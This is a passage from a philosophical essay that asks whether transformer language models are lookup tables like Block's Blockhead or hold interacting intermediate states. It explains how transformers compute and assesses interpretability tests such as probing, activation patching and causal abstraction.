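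Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suggest a position between the two. They require a system's inputs and outputs to connect it in some natural way with the surroundings that its thoughts are about, without saying what the connections must be made of. A snake-like creature could meet this condition with its eyes and tail, and the burned man would presumably meet it too. The Bolivian economy would not, if its inputs are credits and debits that its owner has merely paired with sights and sounds. What counts as "natural" is open to dispute, but the condition rules out Block's clearest example without requiring human limbs or nerves.

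Block's other example of liberalism is a robot with little men in its hollow head. A card on the wall shows a letter for the robot's current state, and lights show what its sense organs are receiving. One man's only job is to wait until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. In a larger version, a billion people in China do the men's jobs by radio, and satellites display the letter. The system has the same functional organisation as a person, at least on the version of functionalism that identifies each mental state with a state of the whole machine. Block thinks we should doubt whether it has any mental states, especially experiences.

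As Block describes it, this robot works like Pelczar's workbook. The card does the job of the open sheet, and each man does the job of one row. The card shows a single letter, with no parts that stand for separate beliefs. A functionalist who requires states that combine can therefore share Block's doubt about the robot.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a system in which each Chinese citizen does the job of one neuron, dialling certain numbers when certain others have called. Someone could change one citizen's state without changing the rest, and what happened next would depend on all the citizens' states. They argue that this system has beliefs, and that people doubt it only because they can't take in something so spread out. A highly intelligent microbe travelling through a human brain might see only simple signals passing back and forth, and wrongly conclude that the brain had no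 intelligence.

Block's doubts about the Chinese system mainly concern experience. In the *Introduction* to a volume on his philosophy, Pautz and Stoljar report that he regards the system as intelligent, unlike Blockhead, because it has the right computational properties. He leaves it to empirical research to identify those properties. His verdict is easier to defend for the version with a citizen for each neuron than for the version with a single letter on display. Apart from its size, the single-letter version is hard to distinguish from a lookup machine.

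Block has a further reason for treating the robot differently from the Martians, whom nobody designed to imitate anyone. Somebody designed the robot to act like us, and that design explains its winces and screams without supposing that it is in pain. He concludes that if our only reason to think a system has a mind is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences in how it processes information are reasons for doubt. A system that processes information differently might still think, but these doubts make it reasonable to find out how an imitation of human conversation works before deciding whether it thinks.

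## How a transformer computes, and where it could hold intermediate states

Nobody can build Blockhead, but millions of people now talk to large language models, which reply sensibly to almost anything. Most of these models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer is a neural network, a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. Developers train the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights until it predicts well how a text will continue. They then train it further on examples of good conversation.

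### One run from text to prediction

Software first divides the text into tokens. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 receives the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models can struggle with arithmetic.

The network then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. The vectors pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block.

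Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention can bring information about the class to the position of "it". At every position the network computes three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at "it" with the key at each position up to and including that one, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The position of "it" then receives a mixture of the values:

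information received at position i = Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ, summed over every position j up to i

The share aᵢⱼ increases with how well the query at i matches the key at j. If "class" has a share of 0.9, most of what arrives at "it" comes from "class". Each layer does this several times in parallel, so it can capture different relations between words.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and combines the numbers it finds there. Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there:

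x → x + attention(x)

x → x + feed-forward(x)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each block reads the sum and adds to it, so later layers can use a result from an early layer unless something has cancelled it. After the last layer, the network uses the sum at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text is "To be or not to", the token "be" should have the highest probability.

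The whole run is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network holds during it are called activations. If a transformer has intermediate states, the activations are the place to look for them. A model with 40 layers that reads 1,000 tokens computes 40,000 running sums before it makes its prediction, and someone with access to the computer can change any one of them during the pass.

### Writing a reply one token at a time

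To write a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The activations at each position depend only on the token there and the ones before it, so the software keeps the earlier keys and values in a cache and reuses them instead of recomputing them. If someone deleted the cache, the network could rebuild it by processing the text again, and its next prediction would be the same, apart from rounding errors.

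A transformer therefore resembles the direct table in that each takes the whole history and returns an output, and neither needs to carry anything else from one turn to the next. As Hoel argued, a table could in principle give the same outputs as the model.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) reports a game in which a player asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number fits. The transcript contained its answers but no secret number for it to refer back to. The paper points out that a model could play without having a number in mind, by keeping its answers consistent with one another. A model that played this way would resemble a direct table, which, if carefully programmed, would give perfectly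 consistent answers without having a number in mind.

If a transformer thinks and the direct table doesn't, the difference must lie in what happens during a forward pass or in the text the model writes before it answers.

### Too many texts to list

julianrdcosta's calculation for Pythia-12b concerned texts of up to 2,048 tokens, but much shorter texts are enough to show that a transformer's weights cannot hold a complete direct table. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts just twenty tokens long is

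50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Millière and Buckner report that Google's PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters, and mention a rumour that GPT-4 has well over a trillion. With a trillion parameters, there would be about 10⁸² of these texts for each parameter. Even three-token texts would outnumber the parameters, since there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, of them.

Most possible texts of twenty tokens are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves too many for a model to store individually. If only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10²⁰ texts, or a hundred million for each parameter in a model with a trillion parameters. The training text is also too short to include them all. PaLM 2 was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which contain at most 3.6 trillion different twenty-token sequences.

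So the model must use the same weights for a great many texts, but the counting argument doesn't show how it uses them. A table indexed by only the last two tokens would need 50,000², or 2.5 billion, rows. It could continue a text of any length, but badly, because it would ignore all the earlier tokens. A table that grouped texts in a more useful way might continue them quite well.

### Whether a model could be an approximate table

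Neural networks can memorise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of examples that researchers had labelled at random, leaving no principle to find. They propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models, to be kept until evidence refutes it. In their 2026 survey, they say language models are not literally Blockheads, because their capacity to memorise is limited and they write text that did not appear in their training data. But they also describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who thinks the models do well only on cases close enough to their training examples. This sceptic can point to tasks on which a model does much worse when the wording changes.

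Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses how models handle new cases to argue against the view that they only look up answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. If a model can answer questions unlike those in its training data, it is probably not just retrieving answers.

One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game. When they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, the model made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent with that quarter included. In another study, Patel and Pavlick showed a model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they rotated the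 codes, so that every pairing was new but the colours kept their relations to one another, the model scored 36 per cent. When they paired codes and names at random, it scored 13 per cent.

These results are evidence against a table of training examples, but not against a complete table, which would also have entries for the missing games. The counting argument excludes the complete table. An approximate table is harder to exclude because it can respond to inputs it hasn't stored. Yetman describes a translator that stores the French word "chat" with the letter pairs "ca" and "at", and "chaton" with a group that includes "ki", "it" and "tt". Given "kitty" for the first time, it outputs "chaton" because the letters fit the second group best.

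Yetman replies that the stored groups are representations, so this translator is an example of the representational view. Yetman takes a representation to be an internal state that carries information about something and helps cause reliable behaviour towards it. The reply may be right, but representations alone are not enough for functionalists, who need intermediate states that interact. The translator's choice of group is an intermediate state that leads straight to a stored answer, without first combining with anything else. A transformer that worked like an enormous version of this translator would have representations but still do only one lookup.

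Yetman accepts that models sometimes look answers up, and does not claim that the representations are beliefs. Yetman also does not think that any behaviour can prove that a system has representations. For example, a woman who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven before may have used a map, but she may also have been turning right at every corner out of habit.

### A neural network that is a lookup table

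A network with layers doesn't necessarily compute in stages, and it can still be a table. For example, we can turn the 1,000-row adding table into a network with two layers of connections.

The network has thirty input units, ten for each digit. One outputs 1 if a is 2 and 0 otherwise, another outputs 1 if b is 3 and 0 otherwise, and so on. The middle layer has 1,000 units, one for each row of the table. The unit for 2, 3, 4 adds up the signals from "a is 2", "b is 3" and "c is 4", subtracts 2, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It therefore outputs 1 only when all three digits match. Its connection to the output has a weight of 9, so the network then outputs 9.

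For any three digits, exactly one middle unit is active, and it acts as one row of the table. Changing the outgoing weight of the unit for 2, 3, 4 from 9 to 12 would make the network's output wrong for that input and leave every other output correct. The network has no unit for the sum of a and b.

A different network could work like the adding program, with one middle unit that holds a + b, another that holds c, and an output that adds the two. This network also has two layers of connections, so you can't tell it from the table by counting layers. Making the table deeper wouldn't turn it into an adder either. If fifty more layers passed the 9 along unchanged, the network would still be looking up the answer.

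Real feed-forward blocks have the same general form as the table network. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, write the output of a block as a sum over its units:

feed-forward(x) = Σ f(x · kⱼ)vⱼ, summed over every unit j

Here kⱼ is a pattern stored in the weights leading into the unit, f(x · kⱼ) is how strongly the unit responds to x, and vⱼ is the vector the unit adds to the running sum. If each unit responded to just one input, the block would be a table with one row per unit. The counting argument shows that no model has a unit for every text, but a block could contain a small table for part of a task.

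### Weights fixed in advance

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson objected that nothing in the lookup robot changes except which node is active. A transformer's weights don't usually change during a conversation either. Its developers set them during training, just as the robot's makers set its responses.

But we should compare a thinker's thoughts with the transformer's activations, not its weights. The weights are more like the adding program's rule for adding, which is also there before anyone types a digit. During a conversation the activations change, and the network computes later ones from earlier ones. Similarly, a person's thoughts change in the second it takes her to add two digits, though her knowledge of arithmetic hardly does. If someone changes an activation in a transformer's tenth layer, the eleventh layer computes with the changed numbers, without any change to the weights. In the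 lookup tree with seven nodes, by contrast, rewriting node B left nodes D and E as they were.

This is the kind of dependence that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson found missing, but a network can have it and still be a lookup table. The network with 1,000 middle units, for example, also computes its output from earlier activations. The psychologists Gallistel and King, whom Yetman quotes, describe a view on which experience rewires a neural machine "to implement a new look-up table". Whether this is true of a given transformer depends on what its weights make the activations do, and functionalists need the activations to carry content and combine.

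### How many steps fit into one pass

A transformer that does work in steps can take only a limited number of them in one forward pass. Suppose a text says that a ball is under one of several cups and then describes a series of swaps. Where the ball is after each swap depends on where it was before:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here sₜ is the ball's position after swap t, and xₜ is the swap. If the network computes s₁ in its sixth layer, it cannot use that result to compute s₂ until the seventh. Mozer and colleagues explain that each new state has to sit in a deeper layer than the one before, until no layers are left. Moving on to the next token doesn't help, because its vector starts at the first layer, and the first six layers can't use s₁, which was computed in the sixth.

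Lepori and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Fred, who takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In the model Gemma 2, they found that the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the early layers and clearly represented a riverbank only in deeper ones. The early layers can't use the deeper layers' result when they process the following words, so a model may then generate text saying that Fred will find a cash machine there. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

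Some tasks can be done partly in parallel. Suppose the task is to find whether the number of 1s in 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 is odd or even. Going along the row and keeping a tally takes eight steps. A transformer could instead work on all four pairs at once, getting odd, even, odd and even. It could then combine neighbouring results to get odd and odd, and combine those to get even. This takes three layers, and a row of n digits takes about log₂ n. The results for the pairs are intermediate states that combine, although few people would do the task this way.

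Networks don't always learn a method that works for every row. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that transformers trained on this task count the 1s and then convert the count to odd or even. These transformers fail on counts that did not appear in training. The count is an intermediate state, but the step from the count to the answer looks rather like a lookup in a short table.

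Other tasks probably have no shortcut that works at every length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives the example of keeping track of five items as they change places, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds the shell game and chess moves written in certain notations. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do these tasks for texts of unlimited length. The conjecture is that some problems can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but not by circuits of fixed depth. It does not determine what a model can do with short texts.

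*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested recent models on long lists of changes to variables. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well when each change simply gave a variable a new value. When the changes added to a variable's current value or swapped the values of two variables, the models fell to chance at input lengths somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A machine that computes the state with limited resources would fail this way, as would a person following thousands of swaps, but Blockhead would not, because a complete table would be right at every length it covered.

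### Reasoning in writing

Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply. This gets around the limit on depth, because the model turns a result from its deepest layers into words, and those words become input to the first layer of the next forward pass. If it writes down where the ball is after every swap, each pass only has to handle one swap.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that the text grows with the number of steps. Mozer and colleagues find writing out the steps an odd substitute for ordinary understanding, because someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep reminding herself how two characters are related. They would prefer networks that pass results from later layers back to the early layers without putting them into words.

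Zhang and colleagues studied small transformers that wrote down their steps. The puzzles had sixty possible states and sixty possible moves, and the model had to write the new state after each move. The model's next state was still almost always right when the researchers replaced an older written state with a wrong one, but its accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent when they replaced the latest one. The model evidently worked out each state from the latest written state and the next move, and someone could change either of these without changing the other.

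They also looked at the units in the last feed-forward block. There are 3,600 combinations of a state and a move, and sixty of them lead to each new state. The researchers could match 90 per cent of the units to a particular new state, because each responded mainly to combinations that led there. So the model may well look up each step, like the adder built from two tables, which looks up a sum and then uses it with the next digit. Its method was also far from general. A version trained on up to twenty moves was right 99 per cent of the time at twenty, 53 per cent at twenty-three and never at thirty.

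If we count the written reasoning as part of the machine, it is like the string searcher's record of the conversation, except that it also contains results the model has worked out. But experiments that change only the text cannot show that the model isn't a table, because the text is the input to the next pass, and a complete direct table would have entries for the altered texts too. That table would match the whole text, so it would need a separate row for each series of moves, even when several led to the same state.

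A written intermediate result may also have no effect on what the model writes next. In another of the guessing games, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons in writing chose 42 and correctly told the player that the number was lower than 60. The player then guessed 42, and the model answered "lower", although its chosen number was in the text it had just processed. The way to find out whether an intermediate result, in words or in activations, helps produce what comes next is to change it and see what else changes.

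## Testing for intermediate states by intervention

Researchers often look for an intermediate state by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some variable from activations recorded at one place in a network over many inputs. If a network adds three digits and a probe can predict the sum of the first two, the activations carry information about that sum. But the network may not use that information, and functionalists need states that help produce the output.

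### Why reading a state is not enough

A probe can find a sum even in a network that never computes it. The network that works as a 1,000-row adding table has one middle unit for each row. A probe could give a weight of 5 to the unit for 2, 3, 4, a weight of 7 to the unit for 5, 2, 6, and so on, so that its output always equals a + b. Other weights would make its output equal b + c or a × b × c. The middle layer identifies the three digits, so it carries information about anything that can be calculated from them, but the results of those calculations are in the probe's weights.

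A probe can also find information that plays no causal role in a network's behavior. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a small network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron outputs −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe would find the gender in this neuron, even though the model would behave exactly as before.

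*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for an internal state to represent something in a task. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only whether the state carries the information, so finding out whether the network uses it requires changing the state.

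### Copying a state from one run into another

The usual way to do this is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activation at a chosen place.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activation at that place with the recorded one.
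3. Let the later layers compute from the replacement, and compare the output with the normal one.

In an interchange intervention, researchers copy the internal state at one location in a model from one run, called the source, into another, called the base. If the base run then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that location helps the model recall where a landmark is.

Patching can show what a state holds as well as whether the network uses it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The base input is 2, 3, 4, which normally gives 9, and the source input is 5, 2, 6. If the patched state holds a + b, the network adds 7 from the source to 4 from the base and outputs 11. If the state holds b + c, the network adds 8 from the source to 2 from the base and outputs 10. If the network doesn't use the state, the output stays at 9.

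One pair of inputs is not enough, however. A state that held only c would also give 11, because 2 + 3 + 6 happens to equal 5 + 2 + 4. A different source, 7, 1, 3, separates all the possibilities:

| What the patched state holds | Output with source 5, 2, 6 | Output with source 7, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 11 | 12 |
| b + c | 10 | 6 |
| c alone | 11 | 8 |
| Everything about the input | 13 | 11 |
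| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

### Matching a network to an algorithm

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher first writes the algorithm as a high-level model, a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. For the adding program, the variables are a, b, c, the intermediate sum s and the output. The researcher then assigns each variable its own part of the network and a rule for translating that part's activations into a value of the variable. Parts of the network can remain unassigned.

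The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues write this as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the high-level model, i is an intervention on L, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on H. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the high-level variables. So intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model and running it.

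The adding network has 1,000 possible bases and 1,000 possible sources, which make a million pairs. If patching the part assigned to s gives a′ + b′ + c for every pair, where a′ and b′ are the source's digits, that part has the same causal role as s. No one can test every pair of texts in a language model, and Millière and Buckner note that in practice researchers who study large models look for an approximate match. These researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of tested pairs for which the patched network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

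This accuracy is above zero even when the hypothesis is false. If the network doesn't use the patched state, its output still matches the prediction for s whenever the base and source have the same a + b, which happens for 6.7 per cent of pairs. If the state holds everything about the input, the output matches whenever the two inputs have the same third digit, as they do in 10 per cent of pairs.

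Patching can also test directly whether the states interact. With the base 2, 3, 4, someone could copy s from the run on 5, 2, 6 and c from the run on 7, 1, 3. If the network has separate states for s and c, it will output 7 + 3, or 10. Neither patch alone gives that answer, and the output after either patch depends on what the other state holds. The result also meets the condition about misrepresentation, because the state assigned to s holds 7 although the base's first two digits add up to 5, and the output is wrong by the corresponding amount.

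### What patching shows in a lookup table

The same procedure applies to the 1,000-row adding table. Suppose the table has a single pointer, which is at row 2, 3, 4 in the base run. Replacing its position with the one from the source run moves it to row 5, 2, 6, and the table outputs 13. Patching the pointer always produces the source run's answer, so its accuracy is the 10 per cent expected of a state that holds everything.

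A table with search registers is harder to detect. If the machine copies each digit into its own register before finding the row, patching the first two registers at the same time makes it look up 5, 2, 4 and output 11. This works for all million pairs. The definition lets a researcher assign both registers to s and map their contents to their sum, so the adding program counts as a causal abstraction of this machine even though the machine never adds.

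The definition allows this because it ignores distinctions within a part. The registers still hold 5 and 2 separately, and would hold different values if the source began with 4 and 3, whereas in the adding program both sources leave 7 in s. A fault in the table can reveal this difference. If the entry for 5, 2, 4 is changed from 11 to 12, patching the registers from a source that begins with 5 and 2 gives 12, but patching them from one that begins with 4 and 3 still gives 11. No fault in the adding program's second step could make the two sources give different results, because that step receives only the 7.

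A tree searcher can also pass an easy version of the test, because patching the active node in the seven-node tree works just like patching a running total. To tell the tree from a program, a researcher needs an algorithm with at least two variables that can change independently.

Suppose the judge in the base conversation is called Pradeep and is talking about the weather, while in the source he is called Michio and is talking about opera. If a program kept the name and the topic in separate registers, patching the name would produce a conversation with Michio about the weather. Patching the tree's active node changes both the name and the topic, which produces the source conversation. If the nodes are numbered arbitrarily, copying only some of the bits that encode the active node doesn't separate the name from the topic either.

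The direct table has even less to patch. Replacing its key is the same as giving it a different conversation, and replacing the entry it has found changes only the reply. So to show that a machine isn't a table, a patch must do more than change the output as predicted. It must change one variable while leaving another in place, and the result must not depend on a separate stored entry for each combination of values.

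### Looking for states spread over many neurons

These tests assume that the researcher knows which parts of the machine to patch. In a trained network, a variable rarely has neurons to itself. It may instead correspond to a direction, a weighted combination of all the numbers in an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, a researcher can patch along it by computing

x_patched = x_base + (p_source − p_base)v

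where p is the amount of v in each activation. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the base run. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a full statement of the theory, includes such interventions under the name of distributed interchange interventions. A method called distributed alignment search finds the direction by training. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts v until patching along it gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

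This makes it possible to find states that no single neuron holds, but it also makes the table network look like an adder. We can give each of its 1,000 rows a score of a + b − 9, where 9 is the average value of a + b. The squares of these scores add up to 16,500. Let v be the direction in which each middle unit is weighted in proportion to its row's score.

The base 2, 3, 4 has a score of −4 and the source 5, 2, 6 has a score of −2, a difference of 2. Patching along v therefore adds 2 × score ÷ 16,500 to every unit. Each unit's outgoing weight is its row's answer, so the output changes by

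(2 ÷ 16,500) × Σ(score × answer) = 2

The sum over all the rows is 16,500, because c varies independently of the score and so contributes nothing. The output rises from 9 to 11, and the same calculation gives the right result for all the other pairs. The network therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, even though it only looks up answers.

The patched activation reveals this. In a normal run, one middle unit outputs 1 and the rest output 0. After the patch, the unit for 2, 3, 4 is still close to 1, but 899 others have tiny values, many of them negative, which these units can never produce by themselves. The 11 comes from adding up small contributions from all over the table.

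### Activations that would never occur

Patching often gives a real network activations that it doesn't normally have. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and found that all three shifted activations away from their normal values. It is easy to do this by accident when combining parts of two normal activations. Suppose a network's normal activations for some category lie within a circle of radius r. A point with the horizontal coordinate of the circle's right edge and the vertical coordinate of its top is r√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle.

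An abnormal activation is harmless if the later layers ignore what is abnormal about it, but it can also produce the expected output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns inputs to category A or B. To turn a B activation into an A activation, they add the average difference between the two categories. The network's decision changes to A, but for one of the two B inputs it changes only because of a unit that is never active for a real A or a real B. The successful patch therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises an A.

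They propose adding a penalty to the search for a direction, to keep patched activations close to normal ones with the same values of the variables. In a small artificial test, the penalty reduced a measure of the distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on categories that the search had not used. They warn that a patch closer to normal may still not use the normal route. In the table network, though, requiring normal activations would be decisive, because the nearest normal activation to the patched one is the base's own, which gives 9.

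### Directions that join unrelated states

Makelov and colleagues describe a related way that patching can identify a variable the network doesn't use. One direction in an activation may differ between the base and the source but have no effect on later layers, while another could change the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but patching along a direction halfway between them does, because the patch creates a connection that the network didn't have, in which the difference in the first direction moves the activation along the second.

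They found such a case in a task where a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends "Kristi gave it to", so that the next name should be "Juana". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in a feed-forward block that seemed to hold the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this block contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that seemed to hold the same information, and experiments on how other parts of the model used it supported that result. They conclude only that a successful patch needs support from other evidence, not that patching directions is useless.

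*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes whether such cases are illusions. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, a direction that a network uses may lie partly among the directions that later layers ignore, so a patch isn't misleading just because it uses them. This seems right, but Sutter and colleagues' own work on parasite features shows that the problem doesn't depend on ignored directions.

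A parasite feature joins two directions that are causally unrelated when the network runs normally. Activity along the first differs between two kinds of input, and changing activity along the second can change the output. The network may use the first direction for some other purpose, or not at all. Sutter and colleagues trained a patch on a language model, Pythia-1b, so that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't follow one. Yet copying the state from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely.

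That example is clearly not part of the model's grammar, but the researchers' other main example looks quite plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The researchers looked for a state in Llama 3.1 8B that records whether to carry. Copying this state from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. They found a patch that did this, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation of the activations. But when they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. The model therefore hardly needed this state to add, even though patching it could control the answer.

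### When removing a state changes nothing

The small drop in accuracy is good evidence against that state, but Sutter and colleagues say it isn't conclusive, because language models can compensate for damage. Makelov and colleagues cite experiments by McGrath and colleagues in which later parts of a model, normally inactive on a task, took over when an earlier part was removed. Similarly, if the adding program kept a spare copy of s and used it whenever the original was missing, deleting the original would leave every answer correct even though the program had been using s.

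A patch can fail for the same reason. If a network holds a variable in two places and a researcher changes one of them, the other may keep the output unchanged. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by patching several places at once, but they have to know where the copies are.

### Effects larger than the whole state's

A learned patch can also have a suspiciously strong effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that copying part of a state from the source often moves the output further than copying all of it. In one small model processing film reviews, a direction found by distributed alignment search moved the answer about three times as far as the whole state did.

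Copying one part can change the output more than copying everything, and this isn't always a fault. With the source 7, 1, 3, copying a + b into the adding network raises the output from 9 to 12, but copying everything raises it only to 11, because the source's c is smaller than the original c. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

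The usual training goal rewards a direction more the further it moves the output, whether or not it isolates the variable better. When the researchers changed the goal to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place, because the whole-state patch involves no training and transfers only what the network computed there. In a lookup table with one pointer, that comparison would show that the place matters, but not that it holds a sum.

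### Maps that can find any algorithm

So far, the maps from activations to variables have been linear, meaning they only rotate, stretch or combine directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks seem to hold information in more complicated forms. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. This result is a neural-network counterpart of Putnam's argument about the rock.

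The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

These conditions are easy to satisfy, at least approximately. Roughly speaking, if each input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from it, compute the values the algorithm's variables should have, and select a replacement activation that leads to the predicted output. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, much as a probe applied to a lookup table can do the addition itself.

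In experiments, the maps succeeded even when the network couldn't do the task. On the task with the two names, complicated maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained Pythia language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small models that never learned the task. With linear maps, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, although it was sometimes higher.

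In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues use a task about two pairs of objects to show how much the choice of map can contribute to a finding that a circuit implements an algorithm. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One circuit judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements. Another works out the answer from all four objects in a single step, and also records whether the first pair match but doesn't use that record. With a suitable map, the one-step circuit implements the two-step algorithm. But to "set" the judgement about the first pair, an experimenter has to change the record and also rewire the final step so that it considers only the second pair.

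They are inclined to accept that the one-step circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to work out exactly how to control it, but they think this description may explain very little. A functionalist who wants interacting states can be stricter, because interaction requires that someone could change one state without altering the rest of the machine. Rewiring the final step does alter the rest of the machine.

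### Restricting the maps and testing new inputs

Allowing only linear maps is the obvious but imperfect remedy. It makes sense because a network's layers begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs and can therefore easily use information that a linear map can read. But it might miss real states. Geiger and colleagues cite a small recurrent network that stores sequences in a form no linear map can separate. It also lets in false states, because Sutter and colleagues' parasite features need only linear maps, and the table network passed with a single direction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* adds that even an exact match under intervention does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

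Testing the map on new inputs reveals more. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences containing certain names and tested it on sentences containing different ones, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should predict what a system does in cases nobody has examined. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging whether each pair matches, she should be able to do the same with arrows, and the state that held "same" for faces should hold it for arrows too.

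This test identifies the table network. Suppose a researcher looks for the direction for a + b using only inputs in which a is even. In the table network, each row has its own unit, so these inputs don't show how to weight the 500 units for rows in which a is odd. Patches from those rows would fail except by luck, unless the researcher filled in the sums himself. In a network with a single unit for a + b, a direction found from a few examples would work for all other inputs, because every input affects that unit in the same way.

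But testing generalization would not expose the table with separate registers, because copying the first two registers works for every pair of digits. To detect that table, a researcher has to look for faults that affect one pair of digits but not another pair with the same sum. A language model's own mistakes can serve as faults. If a model computes an intermediate answer and its next step mishandles that answer, patching from any input that leads to the same intermediate answer should produce the same mistake.

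## Evidence from questions that need an unstated intermediate answer

Questions with an unstated intermediate answer let researchers look for intermediate states in language models. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person who has never memorised the whole fact must first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Texas, the bridge entity, appears in neither the question nor the answer, "Austin". If a model also identifies the state first, some activation should represent Texas during the forward pass, and replacing it with one that represents California should make the model answer "Sacramento".

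### Why two-step questions are a good test

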